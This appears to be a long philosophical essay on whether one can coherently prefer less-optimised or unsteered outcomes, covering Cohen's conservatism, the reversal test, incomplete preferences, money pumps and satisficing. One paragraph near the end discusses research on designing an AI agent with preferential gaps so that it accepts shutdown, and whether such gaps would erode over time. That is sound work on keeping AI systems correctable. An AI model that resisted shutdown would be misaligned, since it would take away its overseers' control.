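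Imagine two girls with the same musical ability, one by luck and one because her parents chose it. Sandel thought the second case was worse because of the parents' attitude and its effects on society. If talent becomes something people choose, he argued, people will blame those who lack it, and those who have it will feel less obliged to share what they earn. He could hold this view without thinking the second girl has a worse life. As he pointed out, no child chooses her own genes, so she has not lost a choice that the other girl had.

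The effects on society are differences in the end state, so they are reasons to expect bad results from enhancement. The point about attitude concerns how the outcome came about, but attitude and method can vary independently. A mother might use a safe treatment to improve her daughter's memory and still welcome whatever the girl turns out to love. A father might drill his son at tennis from the age of four without any genetic intervention, and Sandel said that this kind of parenting has the same fault as enhancement. His argument therefore counts against a controlling attitude, and only indirectly against the amount of steering.

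### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. He calls this attitude conservative, though it has little to do with conservative parties. One of his examples was All Souls, the Oxford college where he taught. Cohen thought there would be a reason not to tear it down even if a somewhat better college could take its place.

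His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some existing things are valuable in themselves, and not only for what they bring about.
2. Someone who would happily replace such a thing for a slight gain in value cares only about the value it contains.
3. To care only about the value a thing contains is to treat the thing as a means, a container that helps to keep the total high.
4. It is a mistake to treat something valuable in itself as a mere means.
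5. So there is a reason to keep an existing valuable thing, even when replacing it would bring somewhat more value.

The reason to keep a valuable thing can be outweighed. Suppose a statue has a value of 100 and the reason to keep it counts for another 10. A replacement must then be worth more than 110, so one worth 105 is not good enough. Cohen accepted that his attitude was "an expensive taste", since conservatives give up value to keep things that have value. He declined to say how much weight the reason has.

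Premise 2 is the weak one. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines someone who treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, then loses it but gains another of Diana's dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. She might accept the exchange calmly even if she hadn't cared only about value. Nebel also lists things that the argument protects but that don't seem to need protection. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but nobody has a reason to hold on to it when they could have a slightly better one. If All Souls became a Christian rock label and could still change back, Cohen's principle would favour keeping the label, as long as it had some value of its own.

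Other philosophers have looked for a better justification. Samuel Scheffler bases the reason on our attitudes. He argues that valuing something partly means seeing oneself as having reason to preserve it, and that nobody can be attached in this way to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) starts from the fact that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, and that breaking the attachment hurts. This account is easy to accept, but it turns the reason to keep All Souls into a reason to spare people pain, which any utilitarian already recognises. Nebel himself proposes that the conservative reason protects valuable things *for whom* life or events can go well or badly, and that it comes from our concern for their good. This explains well why nobody may kill a happy person to make room for a slightly happier one. Whether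 it covers a college depends on whether anything can be good or bad for a college.

The numbers also create problems. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's paper, points out that a replacement also gains the extra 10 for existing once somebody has made it. The statue counts for 110 in all, so of two possible replacements worth 106 and 115, only the second is worth having. But if the owner wrongly picks the first, it counts for 116 once it exists, and he no longer has reason to exchange it for the one he should have chosen. Bader also asks what the bias implies for bad things. If existence adds 10 to what is good, perhaps it also takes 10 from what is bad. Then an existing nuisance worth −100 counts as −110, and replacing it with one worth −105 seems an improvement. Once the new nuisance exists, it counts as −115, so replacing it with one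 worth −110 seems a further improvement. A series of such apparent improvements can lead to misery.

Cohen's argument also protects things whatever their origin. The founders of All Souls planned it, and it has the same claim to protection as a village that nobody planned. If a perfectly engineered city had stood for a century, his argument would be a reason to keep it rather than replace it with a slightly better wilderness. The argument counts against *further* steering when this would replace things that are already good. Cohen also briefly discussed the idea that people must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything, which is close to Sandel's view, but most of Cohen's paper is about existing things.

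### Carlsmith on what nobody controls

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On green* takes up the idea that Cohen left undeveloped. The title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which green is the colour of nature. Carlsmith uses "green" for an outlook that values tradition, restraint and a world that people have not fully mastered. He thinks effective altruists and others who worry about advanced AI tend to dismiss this outlook as a simple mistake.

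Carlsmith's main example is a proposal to cut down a giant redwood for lumber. He feels that this would be wrong, and tries the usual explanations. The forest might contain a future vaccine, other people might enjoy the tree, or animals might depend on it. None of these is what he has in mind when he looks at a redwood. He doesn't think the tree is conscious, and it seems strained to say it has rights. He is left with something he calls respect, which he admits he can't define.

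His other, clearer suggestion is that many of the things people care about most involve something outside themselves that they don't control. He mentions love, conversation, curiosity, surfing and dancing with a partner. A dancer who set her partner's every movement in advance might produce the same steps, but she would be dancing with a puppet. This explains why steering could destroy something good, and it doesn't assume that nature is wise or that old things are best.

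It does not favour leaving the whole outcome unsteered, though. Someone steering very hard towards a good future might deliberately leave much of it alone. A dancer needs a partner she doesn't control, but she can still choose the hall and hire the band. Carlsmith compares a good future to a garden, where people plant and weed but the plants also grow by themselves.

Carlsmith has doubts about his own view. He notices that his respect goes to life forms that are large, old and charismatic, which looks arbitrary. He thinks this respect may not survive reflection and may only be a bias towards the status quo. Appealing to "nature" doesn't settle what to do either, because everything that happens is part of nature, including logging. When people guard the last northern white rhinos day and night, it is hard to say whether they are respecting nature or resisting it. In response to Cohen's view,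 Carlsmith says it is often right to replace a valuable thing with a better one, if the new thing is still better after counting the risks, the downsides of the change and people's fondness for the old thing. His best guess is that much of the value of the future lies in quite radical changes, and that the wrong kind of green could be a catastrophic mistake.

### Suffering that nobody planned

Wild nature is the clearest example of an unsteered outcome, and a great deal of it is horrible. John Stuart Mill wrote in his essay *Nature* that nearly everything people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another happens in nature every day. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae eat from the inside. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and if the population is stable, only about two of her offspring on average live to breed. Most of the others die very young.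 Nobody knows how many of them can feel anything, but if even a small share can, the suffering is enormous.

Deer might starve every winter in a valley that nobody designed, or starve in the same way in an identical valley that someone did design. The designer would have done something terrible, but the deer in the first valley would be no better off for having nobody to blame.

Defenders of unsteered outcomes can answer this by making their claim more modest. Elliot accepted that some natural things, such as disease, are not good, and Cohen's bias applies only to things that already have value. On these views, being unsteered adds to the value of good things, as a signature adds to the value of a good painting, but it does not make a deer's starvation any less bad. Other values can also outweigh it. If dunes are worth a little more because the wind made them, that is a reason to leave them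 alone, but a similar gain in value would be only a weak reason to leave a parasite alone.

### The reversal test

A different objection is that people like what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reports a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with good service, 60.2% chose the combination they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable one that the other group had. In the group with poor service, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and 5.8% chose the better service. It is unlikely that so many customers in both groups happened to have the arrangement that suited them best.

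Bostrom and Ord define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their test applies to someone who thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction. If she thinks it would also be bad to change it in the other direction, she should explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

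In "The Reversal Test", Bostrom and Ord use the example of human intelligence. Many people think that a safe way to raise everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, but hardly any of them would support a safe way to lower it. So they must think the current level is about right. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since only a few of the possible levels can be better than all the levels near them.

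An opponent of enhancement can sometimes explain why a change in either direction would make things worse. Evolution may have found the best size for the human heart relative to the body. The disruption of switching may also outweigh the benefits, as it might if the United States went metric. Bostrom and Ord think neither explanation works for intelligence, because the demands of life today are very different from those on the savanna, and the disruption would happen once while the benefits would last.

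They reinforce this with a story. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. Obviously they shouldn't add fresh poison to stay as they are. But if they don't, they end up exactly as they would have if they had taken the therapy with no poison in the water, so it is hard to see why taking it then would have been bad.

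Someone who thinks history matters can reject the last step. The two populations end up equally clever, but one took the therapy to repair an injury and the other to improve on what it had been given, and Sandel draws his line between these two purposes. Bostrom and Ord say early on that they will mostly set aside the idea that a state's value depends on how it came about, so their test doesn't refute this view. But both populations engineered their own brains with the same therapy, so the difference can't be that only one deliberately changed itself. It has to be a difference in purpose, and a defender of the view must explain why purpose should matter so much when everybody is equally clever and healthy.

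In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo. He leaves open whether this is irrational, and argues that it is sometimes fully rational. Being the status quo may not in itself be a reason to prefer something. But if something valuable already exists and a change would destroy it, that can be a reason to keep it, and the reason exists only because it is the status quo.

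If Nebel is right, the coincidence disappears in some cases. Suppose a town opposes plans to make its old quarter either denser or more spacious. Either plan would destroy houses worth keeping, whatever the current density, so the town need not believe that its ancestors happened to choose the ideal one. This answer is much less convincing for intelligence, because a person who becomes a little cleverer still exists afterwards. It also doesn't help somebody who simply prefers less steering, unless the steering would destroy something.

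### Whether the unsteered outcome simply ranks higher

Suppose that being unsteered is sometimes good. The wild dunes are worth 100 as a landscape and another 10 for their unsteered history, while the engineered dunes that might replace them are worth 105. The wild dunes are then better by 5, and the objector can agree with anyone who prefers them. A person with that preference has shown that premise 1 is false of outcomes optimised by a process, but the wild dunes are still more optimised by the true standard.

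Consequentialists can handle many of Cohen's cases by adding the value of historical significance to the total. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that they can say this significance makes a thing valuable for its own sake. Cohen meant his view to be compatible with consequentialism. Bader doubts that it can be, because Cohen objected to people caring about the value in things rather than the things themselves, and giving a thing more value does not answer that objection. Bader finds it more promising to say that existing things have a *status* that people must respect.

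These two readings lead to different decisions when a council can save two medieval halls only by demolishing a third that is equally fine and old. If age and history are just part of what makes an outcome good, saving two halls is better than saving one, and the council should demolish the third. If each hall has a status that makes it wrong to treat it as a means, the council may have to refuse, even though it agrees that saving two would be the better outcome. Only a refusal on these grounds would mean choosing the outcome that is less optimised by the true standard. Such a refusal depends on a claim about what is right, which some philosophers would try to include in the ranking of outcomes.

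## Whether coherent preferences need a best outcome

Anyone who tries to include such claims in the ranking of outcomes assumes that a ranking exists. The argument that wanting less optimisation makes no sense also depends on a ranking, and that ranking must be complete. The charge of incoherence also has a technical meaning in decision theory, the study of rational choice, where a person's preferences are coherent if they satisfy certain axioms. People sometimes cite a theorem about these axioms as if it settled whether wanting less optimisation is incoherent.

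### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem's proof in 1947. It concerns preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, so an outcome that is certain counts as a gamble too. There are four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
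- *Transitivity.* If she likes one gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Continuity.* If she prefers a first outcome to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good in her eyes as the second.
- *Independence.* If she prefers a cruise to a hike, she also prefers a 50% chance of the cruise to a 50% chance of the hike, provided the other 50% is the same in both cases.

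Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a person whose preferences violate continuity. This person prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by how probable each outcome is.

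Suppose a resident ranks library B first, library C second and library A last. We can set the utility of B at 1 and of A at 0, then find the utility of C by offering her a choice between C for certain and a gamble that yields B with probability *p* and otherwise A. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, the utility of C is 0.7. She must then prefer C to a coin toss between A and B, which has an expected utility of only 0.5.

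None of the axioms concerns what she cares about. A resident who ranked A first could satisfy them just as well, and so could an admirer of unplanned towns whose utilities are 1 for every town that grew without a plan and 0 for every town that somebody designed. The utilities come from a person's preferences, so they can't show that those preferences are right. She also doesn't need to be consciously trying to increase any quantity. Utility is one more measure, and an outcome with the highest utility is optimised for that measure whatever she wants.

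The objector can therefore show that wanting a less optimised outcome is incoherent in this sense only by naming an axiom that the person breaks. The admirer of unplanned towns doesn't break any. Someone who can't rank the three libraries at all breaks the completeness axiom, but many decision theorists doubt that rationality requires completeness.

### Doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had reservations about completeness. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes them asking readers to accept "for the moment" the picture of a person whose preferences are complete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory.

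According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), defenders of the completeness axiom have often argued that "people, in the end, make choices". But a choice is poor evidence of a ranking, because a diner who can't rank the soup against the salad will still order one of them. Psychologists have also found that people's preferences change over short periods and vary systematically with how the options are presented. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* treats the second finding as the more interesting evidence against completeness, because random errors would not explain it.

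A person can satisfy the axiom without having an opinion in advance about every pair of options. Gustafsson compares a person's preferences to a pocket calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. On his account, a person who has never compared two libraries may still have complete preferences. She has a *preferential gap* between them only if, on comparing them, she would rank neither at least as high as the other.

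### Two careers

Someone with a gap in their preferences and someone who is indifferent both prefer neither option, but slightly improving one option can help distinguish the two cases. The philosopher Joseph Raz described somebody choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make the legal career better. It doesn't seem to, which suggests that the careers weren't equally good to begin with.

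Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with a raise is better than the legal career without one.
3. The legal career with a raise is not better than the musical career.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows, because anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. People who resist it usually say that we can't be sure of premises 1 and 3. They argue that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and that we may not know enough about how each would turn out to tell. This is surely true of many real career choices, but it is less convincing when the chooser knows both options well and still finds that a small improvement to one doesn't settle which is better.

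John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but for others there is no fact of the matter about whether they are bald. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way, so it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, and nobody should assert premise 1.

Broome's main argument compares a series of legal careers, from dreadful to magnificent, with one fixed musical career. The dreadful ones are worse than the musical career and the magnificent ones are better. Suppose some in the middle are definitely neither. This middle zone presumably has a vague upper edge, where it is false that the musical career is better and unclear whether the legal career is. But Broome also holds that if it is false that one thing is better, and not false that the other is, then the other *is* better. This principle makes the legal careers at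 the edge better than the musical career, so the edge is sharp. He finds a sharp edge incredible, and concludes that the comparison is vague throughout the zone. Critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* judges that they weaken his argument. His view also has simpler support, since everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague.

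In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang rejects the assumption that two comparable things must be better, worse or equally good. She thinks there is a fourth relation, *parity*. In one of her examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal, but we can compare them. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so they are comparable. She thinks one small step in creativity can't turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Many philosophers distrust this argument because it resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something that isn't a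 heap.

In the library example, if B and C are like the two careers, it isn't true that C is worse, whether the reason is parity or vagueness. A resident who wants C might be making a mistake only if the puzzle is due to ignorance.

Parity also removes the assumption that everyone should have the same preferences. Rabinowicz extends the fitting-attitude analysis by saying that two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. One resident can then prefer B and her neighbour C, even if both are fully informed and neither is mistaken.

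### Optimal and maximal options

Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal. But if B and C are on a par and both are better than A, then B and C are maximal without being optimal, since neither is at least as good as the other.

In the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands between two haystacks, finds no reason to choose one over the other, and starves. If the haystacks are equally good, both are optimal and the donkey can choose either. If it can't rank them, neither is optimal, and a donkey that insisted on an optimal option would starve. Both haystacks are still maximal, but starving is not, because either haystack is better. A rule that requires only a maximal option therefore lets the donkey choose either haystack and rules out starving.

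When the list of options is finite and the ranking has no cycles, there is always a maximal option. If you start with any option and keep moving to a better one, you can never return to an option you have left, so you must eventually stop at one that nothing beats. If the ranking is complete and transitive, that option is also optimal. Without completeness, there may be several maximal options and no optimal one.

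Raz thinks it is enough for an option to be maximal, since someone who picks either career has good reasons for her choice. Chang disagrees about options that are truly incomparable, because she thinks only a positive comparison between the options can justify a choice. Parity is such a comparison, so in her view the lawyer and the clarinettist can both justify their choices. If no positive comparison held between the two careers, she thinks neither choice could be justified.

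### A pump for incomplete preferences

The main argument for completeness is that people whose preferences are incomplete can end up paying for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kay, who prefers a seven-day beach holiday with her children to a six-day one, but can't rank either against a two-month course in oil painting.

Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday and a travel agent offers to swap it for the painting course. The course isn't worse, so she may accept. The agent then offers to swap the course for a six-day beach holiday, which isn't worse than the course, so she may accept again. She now has her original holiday minus a day, although each swap seemed reasonable. This is a simple *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off than if she had kept what she had.

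Broome found the same pattern in the story of Abraham, whom God orders to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving Isaac. He may reasonably set out for the mountain, and may reasonably turn back at its foot. But if he does both, the outcome is definitely worse than if he had never left, because his son no longer trusts him.

Elliott Thornley has proposed that Kay never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down, which would block the money pump. After giving up seven days at the beach for the course, she would refuse to swap the course for six. This policy doesn't require her to go against her preferences, since it rules out only an option that she doesn't prefer to the course.

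Kay might instead trade only when she strictly prefers what the agent offers. This policy protects her from the first pump, but it can still leave her worse off than she needs to be. Suppose she starts with six days at the beach, and the agent plans to offer her the course in exchange, then seven days at the beach in exchange for the course. She refuses the first swap, so the agent never offers the second, and she is left with six days when she could have had seven. If she knows what the agent will offer, she does better to compare whole plans at the start, adopt one whose result no other plan beats, and stick to it.

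The same remedies don't help someone with circular preferences. Someone might prefer an associate professorship to an assistant professorship, a full professorship to an associate one, and, because of the salaries, an assistant professorship to a full one. A corrupt dean can charge him a bribe for each move around this circle, because he prefers each trade to refusing it. To stop paying, he must refuse a trade he prefers, whereas Kay only has to choose between options she hasn't ranked. The money pump is therefore a much stronger argument against circular preferences than for completeness.

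### Whether Kay may keep to her plan

Gustafsson thinks the pump still counts against incomplete preferences. When the agent offers Kay six days at the beach in exchange for the painting course, she has already given up the seven-day holiday. He argues that this is a sunk cost and should not affect her choice, so taking the six days can't be irrational. But the two swaps together are plainly irrational, so the fault must lie in the first. It must lie there whatever Kay does later, because later events can't change whether a choice was rational.

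He concludes that Kay should take precautions. If leaving an option could lead to something worse, through choices that are not irrational, and could not lead to anything better, she should not leave it. With this rule, she keeps the seven-day holiday, and the simple pump fails. But he then builds a longer pump that uses the rule against her. Kay again starts with seven days at the beach, and the agent tells her in advance that he will make these offers, one at a time, until she accepts one:

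1. six days at the beach
2. five days at the beach
3. the painting course
4. the painting course, shortened by a day

If she refuses all four, she keeps her seven days. Assume she can't rank either version of the course against any of the beach holidays. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might take the short course or keep her seven days, since neither is better. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the short course, which is worse than the full one, and could not get her anything better than the full course. So she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between five days at the beach and the full course, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with five days, which is worse than six, and could not get her anything better than six. So she takes the six days, although she could have kept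 seven by refusing every offer.

The obvious reply is that Kay should say no four times. None of the refusals goes against her preferences, because she prefers seven days to six or five and doesn't prefer either course to seven days. If she plans to refuse everything and knows she will keep to the plan, the danger that motivated the reasoning doesn't arise.

Gustafsson replies that it would not be irrational for her to depart from the plan if she reached the fourth offer. When she made the plan, she did not prefer keeping the seven days to taking the short course. She left the short course out only because the full one was better, and she can no longer have the full one. He also denies that her confidence that she will stick to the plan makes a difference, since his argument for taking precautions doesn't depend on what she expects to do.

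His argument shows at most that Kay may depart from the plan, not that she must, and keeping to it is all she needs. The comparison with sunk costs also seems weaker than usual here. We criticise people who sit through a dull play because they paid for the ticket, since they would prefer to leave. Kay has no preference that the past could override. When her preferences leave a choice open, something else has to settle it, and what she turned down earlier is at least as good a guide as a coin toss.

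Other philosophers give different explanations of why Kay might keep to the plan. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason to stay with one by committing to it. Broome denies that ending up worse off is irrational in itself. He allows Kay to change her mind as long as she disowns her earlier choice, and finds her puzzling only if she endorses both swaps at once.

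Artificial intelligence researchers have continued the dispute, and some of them expect any sufficiently advanced artificial agent to satisfy the axioms. Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions, one of which he thinks is crucial and likely false. He has a practical interest in the question because he has proposed using preferential gaps to design an agent that willingly shuts down when somebody presses a button. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such gaps would lead an agent to follow a strategy even when another was certain to serve it better. Petersen (2023) claims in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this is false and offers theorems to show it.

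One critic commented on Petersen's post that the proposal only moves the problem to the beginning. The worry is that an agent that keeps to its earlier choices gradually closes its own gaps. After Kay has swapped the beach for the course, she will always refuse six days at the beach, so an observer might think she had preferred the course all along. If this is right, it could be serious for a designer who needs the gaps to last, but it matters less for whether Kay is coherent. She could just as rationally have kept the beach holiday, and her values did not change when she gave it up.

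### Gambles between unranked outcomes

Incomplete preferences also cause a problem without a series of trades. Suppose someone offers Kay one of two free tickets, and a coin toss decides what each ticket gets her. She still can't rank a painting course with free paints against six days at the beach.

| Coin | First ticket | Second ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Seven days at the beach | Painting course |
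| Tails | Painting course with free paints | Six days at the beach |

However the coin lands, she will not prefer what the first ticket gives her to what the second would have given, which suggests that she may take either. But each ticket gives her an even chance of a beach holiday or a course, and the first always gives the nicer version, which suggests that she should take the first. Caspar Hare, the philosopher who devised the puzzle, favours the first ticket. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) also defends the principle behind that choice, that one should prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes one prefers to the other's.

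If they are right, the gaps in Kay's preferences leave her less freedom than they seem to, because she can be required to take one ticket over the other even if, however the coin lands, it turns out no better. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, the independence axiom conflicts with another plausible principle, that nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. Anyone who gives up completeness in such cases must therefore also give up one of these two principles.

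These are reasons to be careful with incomplete rankings, but they don't make Kay's gap a mistake or show which holiday is better. Still, the gap doesn't give anyone a reason to want a worse outcome. Kay may want the course more than seven days at the beach, and on another day she may want six days at the beach more than the course, but she still has no reason to want six days more than seven. Similarly, if libraries B and C are on a par, C isn't less optimised than B by the true standard. If someone removes half the chairs from C, the result is worse than C, whether or not anyone can rank it against B.

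### Wine that keeps improving

A ranking can also be complete and have no best outcome. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Whichever day she opens it, the next day would have been better. But if she waits each day for that reason, she never opens it and gets nothing, which is the worst outcome.

Preferences can be coherent, satisfying all four axioms, even when no outcome is best. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 100 − 50/*n* if its owner opens it on day *n*, and nothing if she never does. It is worth 50 on the first day, 95 on the tenth and 99.5 on the hundredth. She can rank every pair of days, but no day is best because the next is always better.

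In this version, the lack of a best day is hardly a problem. If she opens the bottle on day 100, no later day would have gained her more than half a point. The problem would be much worse if the wine gained a whole point every day for ever, because whatever day she chose, some later day would have been a million points better.

Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which someone offers you more and more money in an endless series of trades, but takes it all back and charges you a fee if you never stop. He argues that rationality can't require you to accept every trade. If it did, you would foresee at the start that you would end up paying the fee, and so would refuse the first trade. He tentatively suggests that you should walk away at the beginning, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. If you planned to stop at the fiftieth trade, you would find no reason to stop when you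 got there. By the same reasoning, the owner of the wine should open it on the first day, when it is worth barely half of what it will be worth within a fortnight. But choosing an arbitrary later day seems worthwhile when the wine will be much better.

But if she picks day 100 and keeps to it, she must open the bottle that day even though she prefers to wait until day 101. Kay never chose against a preference like this. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to do so. But here, someone who follows her preference every day gets the worst result of all, so a person who cares about the wine has good reason to break that rule.

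This kind of trouble can arise without endless time. In a puzzle by Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each of which passes slightly more electric current through his body than the last. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, and each step up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. At every setting below the top, he prefers to go one higher. Yet the top setting is agony, and he would rather be at zero, with no pain and no money. His preferences form a circle, so he prefers some other setting to each one, and none is even maximal. Unlike the owner of the wine, he breaks the transitivity axiom, and many philosophers would say his preferences are irrational. He would still be wise to stop at one of the lower settings, even though he would prefer to go one higher.

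Both of them should knowingly choose something that they rank below an available alternative. That is an exception to the idea that a rational person never does so, but neither of them wants less of what is good. The owner who opens her bottle on day 100 would be delighted to learn that it was really day 101. She settles for less because any choice would have been worse than some other. In the town with three affordable libraries, at least one plan has nothing ranked above it, unless the ranking is circular. A council that knowingly built a worse one therefore couldn't defend its choice by saying that every option was worse than another. It would have to argue that a plan can be good enough to choose even when a better one is available.

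## Choosing the good enough over the better

Suppose the council knows that library B is better than library C. The two libraries cost the same, the builder could start on either next Monday, and this time nobody has promised the archive's donor anything. The council chooses C. When a resident asks why, the mayor agrees that B is better but says that C is good enough.

The mayor is satisficing in the strictest sense, because she knowingly chooses the outcome that is less optimised by the true standard and has no objection to the better one. People usually mean something milder when they talk about settling for good enough.

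### Stopping a search

The economist Herbert Simon brought the word "satisficing" into use in the 1950s. He had in mind people who don't know all their options and go through them one at a time until one meets some standard.

Suppose a woman selling her house gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from $100,000 to $200,000, and each week of waiting costs her $2,000. If she turns down $180,000, the next offer has a one in five chance of being higher, by $10,000 on average. Waiting another week therefore gains her an average of $2,000, which is what it costs. Her best policy is to accept the first offer of $180,000 or more, although she would almost certainly see a higher one if she waited long enough.

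The seller settles for less money than she could get, but not for less overall. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, describes such a seller as satisficing locally and maximising globally. He then changes the example so that a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, which are otherwise the same. Taking the lower one would obviously be irrational. But if $150,000 is acceptable simply because it is good enough, it should be acceptable here too.

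Tenenbaum thinks this leaves defenders of satisficing with a dilemma. If they claim that people may always take something good enough, they must approve of taking the lower offer. If they limit the claim to certain circumstances, such as being in a hurry, it is much easier to believe, but a maximiser can usually use the same circumstances to explain the choice just as well.

The maximiser seems unable to explain why the seller could reasonably stop a little sooner or hold out a little longer, since the calculation gives a single best stopping price. Tenenbaum suggests two replies the maximiser could make. A rule simple enough to use may not distinguish between nearby prices, or the seller's preferences may not settle exactly how much money her peace of mind is worth. In the second case, her preferences have a gap, like Kay's preferences about her holidays.

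### Slote's examples

A real test of satisficing requires someone who knows all her options and how they rank. In *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, Tucker calls such a situation *transparent*. In the 1980s, the American philosopher Michael Slote argued in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* that a rational person may sometimes choose what is good enough over what is better for herself. He admitted that most philosophers would at first find this bizarre, and he relied on examples from ordinary life.

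In one of Slote's examples, a fairy-tale hero with a single wish asks for a pot of gold, although he could have asked for much more. In another, someone who has had a good lunch would enjoy a chocolate bar he could get free nearby, but he feels fine as he is and doesn't bother. In a third, a poor family's car breaks down outside a motel late at night. The manager offers them a free cabin, and goes down her list only until she finds one that is large enough and in good repair.

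None of these people seems confused. The man who declines the chocolate thinks that he would be slightly better off with it but that he doesn't need it. He doesn't think it would make him ill or that pleasure is bad. Slote saw nothing incoherent in declining it, because he held that the best option is not always the most rational one to choose.

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied in 1984 that such a person has no reason to choose the option she ranks lower. If she ranks A above B, she has a reason to choose A over B. Saying that B was good enough explains why she took B rather than nothing, but not why she took B rather than A, which was also good enough. Her only reason for choosing between the two favours A, so choosing B is irrational.

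### Giving up one good for another

Tucker thinks that arguments for satisficing usually support what he calls *motivated submaximisation* instead, which would explain why Slote's characters seem sensible. A person does this if she aims to get as much of some good as she can, but takes less because another consideration counts against taking the most. For example, she might pass up the plan that does the most good overall because a different one is better for her family. Most philosophers accept that this can be reasonable.

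A satisficer, in Tucker's sense, ultimately wants only a certain amount of the good, and she chooses a lesser option because she knows it provides that amount. Someone who aims for a moderately enjoyable evening so that she'll be fresh for a better day tomorrow isn't satisficing. Neither is someone who trains herself to be content with little because she has noticed that contented people have better lives.

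By this test, the motel manager is following Simon's rule, because she stopped reading the list to save time while the family waited. She would be a satisficer if she had two keys in her hand, knew that cabin 9 was nicer than cabin 4 and just as near, and still gave the family the key to cabin 4. We would then suspect that she disliked them.

The hero could have several reasons for making a modest wish. If he can name any sum, he has no best option, like the owner of Pollock's wine, and he has to stop somewhere. If he fears that great wealth would spoil his children, a small pot may be the best wish for him. But if he has to choose between two pots, one twice as full as the other, and knows that neither will harm him, taking the smaller one looks odd rather than modest.

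The chocolate bar is harder to classify because so little is at stake. The man may be avoiding a short walk, or he may not want to become someone who grabs every pleasure on offer. Slote's own account was close to the second explanation. As Tucker (2017) points out in *How to think about satisficing*, Slote's moderate person always has a reason to seek more wellbeing, but not needing more also gives her a reason not to seek it. If so, she is giving up some pleasure for the sake of moderation. Tucker had earlier read Slote as defending satisficing proper, but withdrew that reading. Tenenbaum notes that Slote has since changed his mind.

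### Whether the better option is always required

That leaves few defenders of satisficing proper, but Tucker thinks it can be reasonable. His example is Suzy, who doesn't care about getting as much good as she can, because a good enough option gets her what she really wants.

Tucker defends Suzy by arguing that a reason can *require* a choice, so that ignoring the reason is a mistake, or merely *justify* one. Perhaps the goodness of an option requires us to pursue it only up to a certain point, and merely justifies pursuing more beyond that. Suppose the point is 50, and Suzy can have 40, 60 or 80 without any sacrifice. Taking 40 would be a mistake. She may take 80, but nothing requires the extra 20, so she may also take 60. On this view, she doesn't need the reason Pettit demands for choosing 60 over 80.

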